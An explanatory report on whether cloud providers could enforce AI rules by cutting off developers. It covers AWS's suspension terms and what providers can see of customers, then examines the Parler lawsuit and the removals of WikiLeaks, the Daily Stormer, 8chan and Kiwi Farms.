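# Cloud Providers as Enforcers of AI Rules, and the Precedents for Cutting Customers Off

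## What a cloud company can switch off

Cloud computing companies own large data centres and rent out processing power, storage and networking over the internet. The biggest include Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google. Because their customers' software runs on their machines, they can stop it by refusing to serve the customer. Cloud, hosting and AI companies have cut off social networks, a military unit, users they linked to governments and, by mistake, ordinary businesses.

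A small number of companies supply much of the computing power, or compute, used to train and run advanced AI models. Some researchers and lawmakers therefore want cloud companies to enforce rules on the developers that train these models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that cloud providers should keep records on the largest AI developers, check what they are doing and, in some cases, deny them compute. How much of this a provider could do depends on what it controls, what its contracts permit and what it can see of its customers' activity.

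### Machines, websites and models

The most capable AI models need tens of thousands of AI accelerators (chips built for AI calculations), which must be close together for training. A data centre of that size costs a great deal before it earns anything, so many developers rent. They usually do so through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider owns the building, chips, power supply and network, while the customer chooses how many chips it wants, gets login credentials and runs its own software on them. The provider secures the premises, hardware and network, and the customer is responsible for its own code, data and staff. When training ends, the finished model is a very large file of numbers, known as weights, which is usually kept in storage that the developer also rents. Some developers run their own data centres, or belong to a company that does, so no outside provider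 can cut them off.

Website hosting is a narrower kind of rental, in which the host's machines keep a site's files and send pages to visitors. Cloudflare, a large website-protection company, places its network between the visitors and the host, passes ordinary requests along and absorbs the floods of junk traffic that attackers use to knock sites offline. The host is often another company, and Cloudflare forwards complaints to it if the customer gives no working address for them. When a protection service drops a site, the files stay where they were. The owner can direct visitors straight to the host or look for another protection service, but the site loses that protection until the owner finds a replacement.

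A customer who buys model access holds even less. The customer sends input to a finished model through an app or a programming interface (API) and gets the output back. The AI company keeps the weights and runs the model, so closing the account immediately ends the customer's use of that model, though it doesn't affect any model the customer trained elsewhere. Heim and colleagues left such services out of their proposal, which covers renting hardware flexible enough for customers to train their own models.

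### From locked account to deleted data

To cut off a customer, a cloud provider starts with the account. Everything the customer does in the cloud, from starting a machine to opening a file, is a request that carries the customer's credentials, and the provider can refuse all these requests at once. According to an answer in *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*, a thread on AWS's help forum re:Post, every call to AWS's services fails after a suspension, and the customer can't reach its data or its running machines.

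Providers differ in what they do with a suspended customer's machines. Google Cloud shuts down the customer's running jobs when it suspends a project, its term for a bundle of resources under common ownership. According to the answer on AWS's forum, AWS does not immediately "terminate" running machines. AWS uses "terminate" to mean delete, so a machine that has not been terminated may still have been stopped. Even a stop sets an AI developer back. A training run can last for weeks, and the software saves a copy of the half-trained model at intervals. If the chips stop, the developer loses the work done since the last saved copy, and if the copies are in the same account, it cannot fetch them to continue training elsewhere.

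Stored data usually remains for a while after the provider shuts off the machines. After a suspension, AWS gives the customer 30 days to get the account reinstated and then closes it. Sixty days after that, the closure becomes permanent and AWS deletes the contents. Google marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension and deletes it fully about 30 days later, although it can delete files in its storage service much sooner. In the meantime, the customer cannot access its data, and on AWS it cannot delete anything either. A developer with a second copy at another company can restart there. Otherwise, it has to get the account reinstated before the deadline.

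Traffic to the customer's website also stops, well before AWS deletes the stored data. People find a website by its domain name, and many customers register their names with the company that hosts their machines. AWS describes the sequence for customers who close their own accounts, and a forced closure presumably works much the same way. The company sends daily emails for up to five days and then suspends the domain, so visitors who type the name no longer reach the site. AWS later deletes names it registered itself and hands over those it registered through Gandi, an outside registrar. Any other account with permission to use services in the closed one loses that access. A closure can take several hours to reach every region and service.

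### The contract behind the switch

Large buyers of AI capacity may negotiate contracts of their own, but AWS's public terms show how a provider ordinarily arranges these powers. They begin with an acceptable use policy, the list of things that customers may not do. AWS last changed its policy in July 2021. It forbids customers to

- do anything illegal or fraudulent,
- violate the rights of others,
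- threaten or encourage violence, terrorism or other serious harm,
- promote child sexual exploitation or abuse,
- attack computer systems or networks,
- send spam.

Nothing on the list concerns AI. A developer that trained a hazardous model on AWS would not obviously break the policy unless it also broke a law. But because the policy bans illegal activity, once a legislature passes a rule for AI developers, a customer that breaks the rule also breaks its contract, and AWS can act without adding a clause. Google Cloud's suspension terms are more specific, with a section on "Generative AI Safety and Abuse" added in October 2024.

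When somebody complains about a customer, AWS normally starts with a warning, which it calls an abuse notice. According to AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs*, staff trace the complaint to an account, partly from the IP address (a machine's numeric address on the internet) that was active at the time, and email the complaint to the customer. The customer can fix the problem, dispute the complaint or ask for more time. If the customer does not reply within 24 hours, AWS may block the resources involved or suspend the account.

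The stronger measures, suspension and termination, come from AWS's Customer Agreement, last updated on 1 June 2026. Termination ends the contract, but a suspended customer is still bound by it and owes whatever fees AWS bills for the suspension period.

| Step | Grounds | Time the customer gets | Stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse notice | A complaint of abuse | Usually 24 hours to reply | Stays available unless AWS blocks it |
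| Suspension | Security risk, possible fraud or legal liability, material breach, unpaid bills, insolvency | None; takes effect on notice | Stays in place, out of the customer's reach |
| Termination for breach | A material breach | 30 days to put it right | AWS makes no promise to keep it |
| Immediate termination | A problem that the customer cannot remedy, or has not remedied after 30 days of suspension; a change in AWS's relationship with a technology supplier; the law or a government request | None | AWS makes no promise to keep it |
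| Termination for convenience | Any reason | 30 days | AWS leaves it in place for 30 days, and the customer can retrieve it once it has paid its bills |

AWS does not have to take these steps in order. It can suspend a customer without an abuse notice, and without proving a breach, if it "reasonably" determines that the customer's use could expose AWS or someone else to liability. AWS relied on clauses like this one when it cut off the social network Parler in 2021.

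Termination for convenience makes the rest of the ladder partly optional, because a provider that can wait a month doesn't have to show that the customer did anything wrong. AWS ordinarily promises 12 months' notice before it withdraws an important feature that a customer uses, but only 30 days before it drops the customer. A small website can move in 30 days, but a training run that occupies tens of thousands of chips is harder to move because the developer first has to find that many free chips elsewhere.

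AWS may end a contract immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", which need not be binding orders. But it undertakes to disclose a customer's data to a government only where the law or a binding order makes that necessary. Under these terms, an official could have a customer removed more easily than obtain its data. A customer removed under this clause would also lose the 30-day period for retrieving its data.

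A wrong decision costs AWS little under the contract. The agreement excludes liability for lost profits and service unavailability. For most other claims, it caps damages at what the customer paid for the service at issue over the previous 12 months. Laws in some countries restrict these limits on liability.

### What the provider sees

AWS divides what it holds about a customer into two classes. "Account Information" covers names, email addresses, phone numbers and billing details, which AWS may use in line with its privacy notice. "Your Content" covers the software and data the customer brings and any results the customer computes from them. For an AI developer, this includes the training code, the training data and, on a plain reading, the weights of the finished model. AWS promises not to access or use this content except as needed to run the service or comply with the law or a binding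 order.

A cloud provider gathers technical information simply by operating the machines. Heim and colleagues examined the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them. They found that providers already record which hardware a customer rents and for how many hours, because the bill depends on it. Providers also monitor power consumption and the traffic between machines to keep the service running properly, and some record how heavily each chip is used.

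Some of these records are more trustworthy than others. A customer can give a false name or disguise its location, but it can hardly falsify the number of chips it used, because the provider counts them. If a customer rents 10,000 accelerators for 30 days, the provider knows that it supplied 7.2 million chip-hours, which is the most compute that any single job in that account could have used. The provider can't tell from this figure whether the customer trained one large model or fifty small ones, or ran no AI at all. Heim and colleagues think that patterns in the technical data could reveal some of this. But the provider can't see a model's purpose, its training data or the tests its developer ran without looking at the customer's code and data.

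Providers do catch misuse without looking inside accounts, mostly because the misuse affects someone else. AWS's *Securing compromised EC2 instances implicated in abuse reports*, a guide for customers whose rented machines have drawn complaints, gives examples of network abuse that include floods of traffic against other systems, password guessing, port scanning (probing other machines for openings) and unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. Most of these have a victim who can complain. Misuse on a public website is even easier to catch, because the provider can read the site like any other visitor. AI training has no such victim and isn't open to public view. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to exchange little data with the outside internet, so a developer could break a rule about training without giving any outsider cause to send an abuse report.

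Being unable to see what customers are running also limits how precisely a provider can act. AWS's agreement lets it suspend any portion of its services, so it can turn off particular machines and leave the rest alone. Heim and colleagues rate removing a whole account as highly feasible and note that providers commonly do it. They judge it currently impossible to single out a particular AI model without seeing the customer's code or data. A provider that learned of one dangerous model in an account running dozens would have to ask the customer which machines it was on, inspect the machines, or turn off everything.

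Anyone who wants cloud companies to oversee AI developers has to answer three questions. The first is whether the provider can detect a breach when the rule concerns what a customer does on rented machines, which outsiders are unlikely to notice. The second is whether the threat of a cut-off works, since the customer might be able to move to another supplier, run its own data centre or make itself too valuable to drop. The third is whether the decision is fair, since the provider judges the facts itself, may act before it hears the customer and, for a customer in the United States, answers to an arbitrator only afterwards.

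## Amazon Web Services and Parler, 2021

Parler is a social network that presented itself to American conservatives as an alternative to Twitter. It ran on AWS from June 2018 until the night of 10 January 2021, when AWS suspended its account and the service went offline. Parler sued the next morning, so both companies had to explain their actions in court, partly under oath, and a federal judge had to apply the suspension clauses in AWS's standard contract to the cut-off.

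Just before the shutdown, Parler had more than 15 million accounts and about a million new downloads a day. It left most of its moderation to its users. John Matze (2021), then Parler's chief executive, described in *Declaration of John Matze, Jr. in Support of Parler's Motion* a "jury" of almost 600 volunteers and paid members who flagged posts and voted on whether to remove them, generally after the posts appeared. He swore that AWS had known about this system since it took Parler on as a customer.

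### Seven weeks of reports

In mid-November 2020, AWS began receiving complaints that Parler was hosting threats of violence. According to AWS's *Opposition to Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2021), staff sent Parler two example posts on 17 November and asked whether such posts broke Parler's rules. Two days later Parler replied that it had referred one of them to its "regular contact for investigation". Over the next seven weeks AWS sent Parler's chief policy officer more than 100 further examples (98 according to AWS's notice of suspension), including calls to assassinate politicians and activists, shoot police officers and kill Black and Jewish people.

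The companies disagree about whether the reports counted as notice of a breach. AWS told the court that it had repeatedly notified Parler of violations. Matze swore that, before 8 January, AWS gave no sign that it considered Parler's moderation a breach of contract, and he said AWS was still trying to sell Parler more services. In September AWS had offered to finance Parler through a programme for startups, and in November they discussed moving Parler onto Amazon's proprietary database.

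Matze also attached an email of 16 December from Parler's technical account manager at AWS. The manager sympathised with Parler over the abuse reports, recalled another customer that had drawn more than a dozen a day, and wrote that AWS was "definitely in this journey with you". The email somewhat weakens Parler's claim of complete surprise, since the two companies had evidently discussed abuse reports before January. But a reader of the email would not have guessed that Parler would be offline within four weeks, and neither AWS's brief nor Matze's declaration describes any threat before 9 January to suspend the account.

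### From the Capitol to the shutdown

On 6 January, supporters of President Donald Trump who wanted to overturn his election defeat stormed the US Capitol. Five people died. Two days later, Twitter and Facebook banned Trump. Many of his supporters expected him to move to Parler, and US installations of its app rose by 355% that day.

AWS reported more violent posts to Parler on 8, 9 and 10 January and spoke to its executives about moderation. On one call Matze disclosed a backlog of 26,000 reports. He later told the court that the backlog had built up in seven hours on 8 January, when a rush of new users overloaded Parler's software, and that the company had cut it to under 1,000 by 13 January. AWS was more worried about Parler's proposal to rely almost entirely on volunteers, because it did not believe they could keep up.

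On 9 January Apple and Google removed Parler from their app stores. The same day AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend Parler's account at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on Sunday 10 January. AWS wrote that Parler had no effective process for complying with its terms and posed "a very real risk to public safety". It also promised to preserve Parler's data and help the company move elsewhere.

Parler and AWS disputed when this email arrived. In its *Verified Complaint* (2021), Parler accused AWS of leaking it, because BuzzFeed published it at 6:07 p.m. and Parler's copy was stamped 7:19 p.m. AWS answered that Parler had misread a Central time stamp as Pacific time. If AWS was right, the email arrived at 5:19 p.m., before BuzzFeed's article, and Parler had a little under 31 hours to find a new host.

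On a last call that Sunday night, Matze told AWS that Parler would start screening posts automatically before anyone saw them, and suggested it might buy Amazon's image-recognition software to do so. According to Matze, the AWS team was emphatic that the relationship was over. AWS suspended Parler's account overnight.

### An emergency application

Parler asked for a temporary restraining order that would have made AWS restore service at once, but did not show that it had tried to notify AWS, which the court's rules required. According to the docket published by Justia (2021), the court told Parler to deliver its papers by 5 p.m. that day and gave AWS until 5 p.m. the next day to respond, a shorter period than AWS had given Parler to leave.

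After a hearing by video on 14 January, Judge Barbara Rothstein ruled on 21 January. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) treats Parler's request as one for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until a court has decided the case. An applicant has to show that

- it is likely to win its case,
- it is likely to suffer harm that a later award of money could not repair,
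- the balance of fairness between the parties favours it,
- the injunction would serve the public interest.

Courts in that part of the United States also accept a weaker case on the first point, if it raises "serious questions" and the applicant would suffer much more than its opponent. Judge Rothstein found that Parler met neither test.

Parler's antitrust claim rested on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade but does not cover a company that harms a competitor by acting alone. Parler pointed out that AWS had announced a large contract with Twitter on 15 December, and that Trump, with close to 90 million Twitter followers, might have brought tens of millions of users to Parler. These facts might suggest a motive, but they don't show an agreement between Twitter and AWS. An AWS executive swore that, to the executive's knowledge,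 the two companies had never discussed any action against Parler, and that AWS forbids its staff to discuss one customer with another. Judge Rothstein called Parler's evidence "dwindlingly slight", although she acknowledged that Parler had not yet had a chance to obtain AWS's internal documents.

Parler's claim of business interference concerned its relations with its users. Under Washington state law, Parler had to show, among other things, that AWS disrupted those relations for an improper purpose or by improper means. A company that exercises its contractual rights in good faith does not act improperly in either sense. Because there was no evidence that AWS had plotted with Twitter, the claim was unlikely to succeed unless AWS had broken its contract with Parler.

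### Thirty days to cure

Parler argued that the contract gave it 30 days to cure any breach. The dispute turned on the following parts of the agreement as it stood in January 2021:

- **Section 4.2** made Parler responsible for ensuring that its content, and its users' use of that content, complied with AWS's policies. Section 4.5 added that Parler had to "immediately suspend access" to any content it knew to be in violation.
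- **The acceptable use policy** banned activities that "may be harmful to others" and content that was abusive "or otherwise objectionable".
- **Section 7.2(b)(i)** let either party terminate the agreement if the other committed a material breach and had not cured it within 30 days of receiving notice.
- **Section 7.2(b)(ii)** let AWS terminate the agreement immediately upon notice if it had the right to suspend the customer under section 6.
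- **Section 6** let AWS suspend a customer immediately upon notice for several reasons, including a breach of the agreement.

Parler relied on section 7.2(b)(i). It said that by the evening of 9 January it had removed everything AWS had brought to its attention that day and the day before, so no breach had gone uncured for 30 days. Judge Rothstein replied that Parler had overlooked the next clause, section 7.2(b)(ii), which allowed AWS to terminate the contract immediately if it had the right to suspend Parler. Section 6 gave AWS that right if Parler was in breach. Parler had not denied that some of its users' posts violated the policy, so the judge thought it unlikely to win.

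The companies also argued over whether AWS had suspended Parler or terminated the agreement. AWS said it had only suspended the account. Parler replied that a company planning a temporary suspension does not offer to help its customer leave, and Matze's account of the Sunday call supports that reading. The judge did not have to decide which it was, because the contract allowed AWS to do either on the same grounds.

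On this reading, the 30-day period barely restrained AWS. Any material breach by a customer was also a breach under section 6, so AWS could always use the faster route, but a customer with a complaint about AWS still had to wait 30 days. In *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, one lawyer thought this result "felt unfair", although he accepted that AWS could suspend Parler immediately. Another, Eric Goldman, had no sympathy for the contract claim because such agreements contain so many ways out.

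AWS has since dropped the "otherwise objectionable" clause and narrowed its right to terminate immediately over a breach. Neither change would have kept Parler online, because the policy still prohibits encouraging violence and AWS can still suspend a customer immediately for a material breach.

Parler did not deny the breach, which made the case much easier to decide. Section 6 let AWS act when it determined that a customer was in breach. If Parler had claimed to be complying, the judge might have had to assess AWS's evidence and decide how far to defer to AWS's view of it. An AI developer accused of breaking a rule about training could well dispute the facts, and this order would give a court little guidance on resolving that dispute.

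### Twitter stayed online

Parler's most intuitive complaint was that AWS had punished it but not Twitter, and it argued that AWS's stated reasons must therefore be a pretext. On 8 January, "Hang Mike Pence", a call to kill the vice-president, was among the top trends on Twitter, with over 14,000 tweets. One of the Parler posts AWS had quoted in its notice was also about hanging and carried a hashtag abusing Pence.

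Amazon Web Services answered that it did not host Twitter's feed. It had signed a contract in December to do so but had not started, so it could not have taken those tweets offline. It added that Twitter had since blocked the hashtag. Judge Rothstein agreed that the two networks were "not similarly situated".

This deals with the tweets in question, but AWS was already providing storage, computing and content delivery for Twitter's images, videos and advertisements, according to the press release that Parler quoted in its complaint. AWS could presumably have threatened to withdraw those services, and the court did not consider whether it should have. The account manager also predicted, in the email of 16 December, that moving Twitter's feed to AWS would bring Twitter more abuse reports, so AWS did not expect the feed to be free of abuse.

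A better reason for treating the two differently is AWS's objection, in its notice, that Parler lacked a working system for removing violent posts. By that standard, a network that carries some violent posts can remain a customer if it removes them quickly. The commentator on the *Technology & Marketing Law Blog* who found the contract result unfair also doubted that AWS treated Parler like its other customers, and thought that current events and public relations had prompted the decision. But he did not think that inconsistency alone should give a customer a legal claim.

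### What the judge left undecided

Judge Rothstein refused a temporary order but expressly declined to dismiss Parler's claims. She made no general ruling on what cloud companies owe their customers. Parler did not argue that AWS had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech from governments and not from private companies.

She also did not decide whether the suspension was likely to cause Parler irreparable harm. She accepted that being driven out of business can count as such harm, but AWS disputed that Parler was likely to close, and Parler had admitted that damages could compensate it for much of its loss.

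The judge was much firmer on the public interest. AWS argued that an order to restore Parler would endanger people, particularly with the presidential inauguration due on 20 January, and would prevent AWS from acting quickly against other customers who promoted violence. Parler replied that it was already building a better moderation system. The judge pointed out that the system was not ready, so the same kind of posts would return as soon as AWS restored service. She rejected any suggestion that the public interest required AWS to host them.

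AWS also argued that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act barred the antitrust and interference claims, a defence that the order does not mention. Section 230 protects online services that act in good faith to restrict access to violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable material. Paul Alan Levy, a lawyer at the consumer group Public Citizen, found the argument disturbing because it might protect a company that removed material to hurt a competitor. He still thought people worried about the power of internet companies should look for another example, because nothing in the record showed that AWS had abused its power over Parler.

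Goldman agreed that AWS had acted reasonably and partly blamed Parler for relying on a single supplier for an essential service. Having a second supplier is sensible for a business that can afford one, but it helps only if other suppliers will still take the customer after the first has publicly dropped it.

### Five weeks offline

On the evening of 9 January, Matze told users that Parler would probably be back within 12 hours of losing AWS, and that it had prepared by never relying on Amazon's proprietary technology. But in its complaint, which he verified the next day, Parler said that it had written its website and apps to work with AWS and would have to rewrite code before it could move, and that its attempts to find another host had all failed.

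The complaint was closer to the truth. Rosenblatt (2021) reported in *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* that, according to Parler, six potential providers had turned it down after seeing what happened with AWS. Other suppliers left too. Matze listed the chat service Slack, which Parler used to coordinate its jury, the payment processor Stripe, and ScyllaDB, which supplied its specialised database software. ScyllaDB gave 30 days' notice. Parler also lost access to its own records, so it could not check AWS's claims about its users while the judge was considering them. AWS had promised to preserve the data, but this did not help Parler when it had to answer a brief within a day.

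Parler kept its domain name through Epik, a registrar that had previously hosted the message board 8chan, and got protection against junk-traffic attacks from DDoS-Guard, a company with owners in Russia (O'Brien, 2021, *Amazon doesn't have to restore Parler web service, judge says*). This was enough for a bare-bones page but not for a social network. Parler returned in mid-February, about five weeks after the shutdown, on servers run by SkySilk, a small hosting company in Los Angeles. AWS's suspension had therefore kept the network offline, and most of its users' posts out of reach, during the inauguration.

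When Apple and Google removed Parler from their app stores, people who already had the app could keep using it, and the website still worked. AWS's suspension took both offline. A new host could bring them back, but new users still could not get the app from Apple's or Google's store until that company let it back in. Because all three companies acted within about two days, and the Capitol attack had already damaged Parler's reputation, nobody can say with much confidence how many users Parler lost because of AWS alone.

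According to Law Street Media (2021), Parler dropped its federal suit on 2 March, the day its amended complaint was due, but remained free to sue again. The same day it filed a new suit with 15 claims in a Washington state court. Parler's *Complaint* (2021) said the company had been offline "for over a month" and had lost tens of millions of current and future users. It added claims of defamation and bad faith, and asked for damages. Amazon moved the case to federal court the next day. The Chronicle's *Parler's dispute with Amazon headed back to King County Superior Court* reports that Judge Rothstein eventually returned it to the state court. No judgment on the merits seems to have followed, so the order of January 2021 remains the main ruling on the dispute.

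Parler survived but changed hands. When new owners announced a relaunch, Fortune (2023) reported that they would use a private cloud and avoid AWS. *Ex-Parler Owner Files For Ch. 11 With Over $10M Debt* (Archer, 2024) reported that Parlement Technologies, a former owner, filed for bankruptcy in April 2024 with more than $10 million in debt. The filing came more than three years after the suspension and about a year after Parlement had sold the network, so the bankruptcy is hard to blame on AWS.

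## Earlier and later removals of websites: WikiLeaks, the Daily Stormer, 8chan and Kiwi Farms

Ten years before it suspended Parler, Amazon removed WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. At the end of November 2010, WikiLeaks began releasing about 250,000 US State Department documents, and from Sunday the 28th attackers flooded its Swedish host, Bahnhof, with junk traffic. WikiLeaks then rented servers from AWS, where customers could sign up without screening. Amazon had removed the site by Wednesday 1 December.

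### A call from a senator's staff

Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, announced the removal in a committee statement titled *Amazon Severs Ties with WikiLeaks*. After reading press reports that Amazon was hosting WikiLeaks, his staff asked the company on Tuesday for an explanation. On Wednesday morning Amazon told them that it had stopped. Lieberman said he wished Amazon had acted sooner, and called on every other company hosting WikiLeaks to drop it immediately.

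In a statement reprinted in Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010), Amazon said it had removed WikiLeaks for breaking its terms, which required customers to control the rights to their content and to ensure that the content injured nobody. Amazon argued that WikiLeaks had no rights to classified documents and could not have redacted so many of them carefully enough to protect the people they named. It denied acting because of a government inquiry or because of the attacks, which it said it had fended off. Amazon did not mention warning WikiLeaks or giving it a chance to take documents down.

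WikiLeaks accused Amazon of lying (*WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying*, 2010). Boing Boing pointed out that US copyright law does not protect works of the US government, which makes Amazon's argument about rights look odd. Amazon's argument about injury was stronger, since human rights organisations had already asked WikiLeaks not to expose people whose governments might persecute them.

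Amazon's and Lieberman's accounts could both be accurate. The call may have drawn Amazon's attention to a customer it had not noticed, and Amazon may then have found a real breach. Lieberman's statement describes a request for an explanation on Tuesday and no demand for removal until after Amazon had acted. US law forbids officials from coercing companies into suppressing speech, but coercion is hard to prove when the company insists that it was only applying its contract.

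The removal did little to keep WikiLeaks off the internet. The Associated Press (2010) reported that the site was unreachable for some hours and then moved back to a Swedish provider.

### The Daily Stormer, 2017

Cloudflare long refused to judge the websites it shielded from attack. ProPublica's *How Cloudflare Helps Serve Up Hate on the Web* quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, from 2013: "A website is speech. It is not a bomb." ProPublica also reported that when people complained about hate sites, Cloudflare passed their personal details to those sites.

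Cloudflare first departed from this policy over the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi blog. In August 2017 the blog mocked the people killed and injured at a white-supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. The registrar GoDaddy cancelled its domain name, and two other registrars, Google and Tucows, refused to register it. On 16 August Cloudflare closed the blog's account and barred it from ever signing up again.

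Prince wrote in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* that the "tipping point" was a claim by the blog's team that Cloudflare secretly shared their ideology. He did not give the articles as the reason. Cloudflare's terms let it drop any customer at its sole discretion, and Prince did not mention any warning. New America's *Toeing the Line Between Censorship and Content Moderation* (2017) quotes his blunter email to staff: "the people behind the Daily Stormer are assholes and I'd had enough". Fortune (2017) reported that he also called the decision "arbitrary" and acknowledged that he personally had too much power over what stayed online.

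In the public post, Prince argued that due process matters more here than free speech. In his view, people should be able to know the rules of a system they take part in, and decisions should be public and not arbitrary. His own decision was public, but no customer could have worked out from Cloudflare's rules that the company would drop a customer for a false boast about it. Prince also worried about the next request from a government. Since 2013, Cloudflare had said in its transparency reports that it had never dropped a customer because of political pressure, and he expected such pressure to be harder to resist now.

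The Daily Stormer soon replaced Cloudflare with a competitor called BitMitigate. It had more trouble keeping a domain name, and changed its domain at least 16 times over the following years, according to *Bad Gateway*, Squire's report for the Anti-Defamation League. It also put a copy of the site on the dark web, which readers can reach only with special software.

### 8chan, 2019

8chan was a message board where people posted anonymously and almost without moderation. In August 2019 a gunman attacked a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, apparently after posting a manifesto on the board. The men who attacked mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and a synagogue in Poway, California, had posted there earlier that year. After the El Paso attack, Cloudflare told 8chan that it would stop protecting the site at midnight the same day.

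In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, Prince conceded that 8chan might not have broken the letter of the law. He objected that its operators refused to moderate a community that had inspired several killings, and he described such platforms as "lawless by design". AWS later made a milder form of the same complaint about Parler. Refusing to moderate is a better reason for removal than the one Prince gave in 2017, because it concerns the customer's conduct and other customers could learn from it what to avoid.

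Prince still doubted that Cloudflare had the political legitimacy to decide which content was good or bad. He expected 8chan to come back online, as the Daily Stormer had, and wrote that Cloudflare had "solved our own problem" but not the internet's.

Tucows cancelled 8chan's domain registration, and within a day the registrar Epik and its subsidiary BitMitigate had replaced the board's registration and protection services. Two days later Epik dropped it too. 8chan did not relaunch until November, when it returned as 8kun with protection from the little-known company Vanwatech. *No Calm in The Storm* (2021), a study of websites devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory, found that Vanwatech hosted 11 of the 324 sites it identified, so the company had apparently made a business of serving such customers.

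### Kiwi Farms, 2022

On 31 August 2022 Cloudflare renounced the power it had used against the Daily Stormer and 8chan. In *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, Prince and Starzak wrote that ending security services over repugnant content "was not a power Cloudflare should hold". They compared the company to a telephone company that does not disconnect bigots and a fire department that does not ask about a householder's morals. Cloudflare would still drop customers under sanctions, act on content that was illegal in the United States, and follow court orders. They also reported, without giving figures, that after the two earlier removals many more authoritarian governments had asked Cloudflare to stop protecting human rights organisations, often quoting its own justifications.

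Three days later Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organised harassment, particularly of transgender and disabled people. On 5 August a member had sent police in London, Ontario, a false report of murders, which brought armed officers to the home of a Canadian transgender activist. The activist, a streamer named Clara Sorrenti (Associated Press, 2022), began a campaign to make Cloudflare drop the forum.

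In Cloudflare's *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022), Prince denied that the campaign was the direct cause of the block. He wrote that threats on the forum had escalated over 48 hours into an "immediate threat to human life". Cloudflare had spent two weeks reporting posts to police in several jurisdictions, but the police were not acting as fast as the danger was growing. No procedure existed for a provider and the authorities to decide together what to do in such an emergency, so Cloudflare decided alone. The forum's owner, quoted in Initial Charge's *Cloudflare Blocks Kiwi Farms* (2022), said that he had received only a "vague suspension notice", without any discussion, and had heard nothing from the police.

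Prince insisted that the policy of 31 August still stood. But the policy contained no exception for emergencies, so a customer who read it that week would have been misled. The episode suggests that a provider that still has this power can't credibly promise never to use it.

Kiwi Farms spent the next two months moving between suppliers. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, reconstructed the sequence:

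- **3 September:** Cloudflare blocks the forum, which stays reachable at a Russian address protected by DDoS-Guard.
- **5 September:** DDoS-Guard drops it.
- **15 September:** DiamWall, its next protection company, drops it too.
- **18 September:** All its addresses stop working, including the one on the dark web.
- **27 September:** The forum returns.
- **23 October:** Zayo, one of about 15 companies that carry traffic across the internet's main routes, blocks it.
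- **30 October:** The forum returns again, later settling at a hosting company that its owner had founded.

### How far down should enforcement go?

Besides the host and the protection service, many other companies stand between the author of a web page and its reader, including registrars, internet providers and browser makers. Prince listed them in 2017 and observed that any of them could block the page, but he did not know which ones should.

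Cloudflare's *Unpacking the Stack and Addressing Complaints about Content* (2019) separates companies that select content from companies that supply infrastructure. Search engines and social networks judge content as part of their business. Their users expect this, and can complain or leave if they dislike the results. Someone reading a website has no such relationship with the company that protects it from attacks, and usually doesn't know the company is involved.

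Infrastructure companies also have cruder tools. A social network can delete one post, but Cloudflare can only withdraw its protection service from the whole site. Blocking one site can also affect others. When Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms, it unintentionally cut off a neo-Nazi group in New Zealand that used the same hosting company. The group received little sympathy, but the same mistake could as easily have cut off a charity.

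The size of these companies makes such errors more serious. By 2022, more than a fifth of the web relied on Cloudflare. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in 2017 that registrars and security firms often have few competitors, and that tactics used against neo-Nazis would soon be used against others. Cloudflare concluded that outsiders have to set the rules for infrastructure and decide the cases, and that an internal appeals body like Facebook's Oversight Board would not be enough.

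This argument is harder to apply to hosting, because Cloudflare changed its position on it. In 2019 Cloudflare counted hosting among the services that companies should supply without regard to content. By 2022 Prince and Starzak accepted an obligation to restrict what Cloudflare itself hosted, including material that incited violence. The French cloud company OVH kept to the older view, telling Gizmodo for its article *The Dirty Business of Hosting Hate Online* that cloud providers "cannot be arbiters of morality". AWS and Google Cloud are hosts too, so Cloudflare's later position gives them less of an excuse for inaction than its earlier one.

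Critics reply that a company shares responsibility for serious harm if it knowingly keeps providing a service that helps a customer cause it. Lieberman made this argument about WikiLeaks. It applies with more force to Kiwi Farms, because Cloudflare had reported posts there as possible crimes and was still protecting the forum from attacks. A telephone company, by contrast, normally doesn't know what its callers are saying. Tech Policy Press' *Is a Tech Company Ever Neutral* also disputes the comparison with a fire department, and criticizes infrastructure companies for rarely citing an existing rule when they act, which leaves a record of ad hoc and often opaque decisions.

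Knowledge of a specific danger seems enough to justify an emergency cut-off when nobody closer to the content will act. It does not justify removing a site for vile opinions, which is close to what happened to the Daily Stormer. Prince had already made a partial concession in 2019, when he wrote that the law might have to enforce rules "further down the technical stack" against platforms that refused all moderation.

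### Did the removals work?

Sites that lost a host, registrar or protection service nearly always found another, according to *On the Infrastructure Providers That Support Misinformation Websites* (Han, Kumar and Durumeric, 2022), which examined the suppliers of 440 misinformation and hate sites and reviewed past removals. Losing advertising networks and payment processors seemed to hurt sites more, although the evidence for this was anecdotal.

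However, a site can return without its audience. Squire tracked the removed sites in two daily lists of the million most popular domains. Alexa compiled one mainly from users of its browser extension, and Cisco compiled the other from domain name lookups. On Cisco's list, the Daily Stormer had fallen to a quarter or less of its former level by late November 2017. Alexa ranked two of the site's replacement domains almost as high as the original, and its list showed a lasting decline only after the site had changed domains about a dozen times. Both lists give only a rough idea of how many people visited.

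8chan offers a more useful comparison because it lost its domain name twice. In 2015 the old registrar let it redirect visitors to a new address, and it regained its ranking in less than a month. In 2019 it had no redirect, its ranking fell by half or more, and its successor, 8kun, never regained the earlier ranking. The second removal also followed a massacre and kept the board down for much longer, so the missing redirect may not explain the whole difference.

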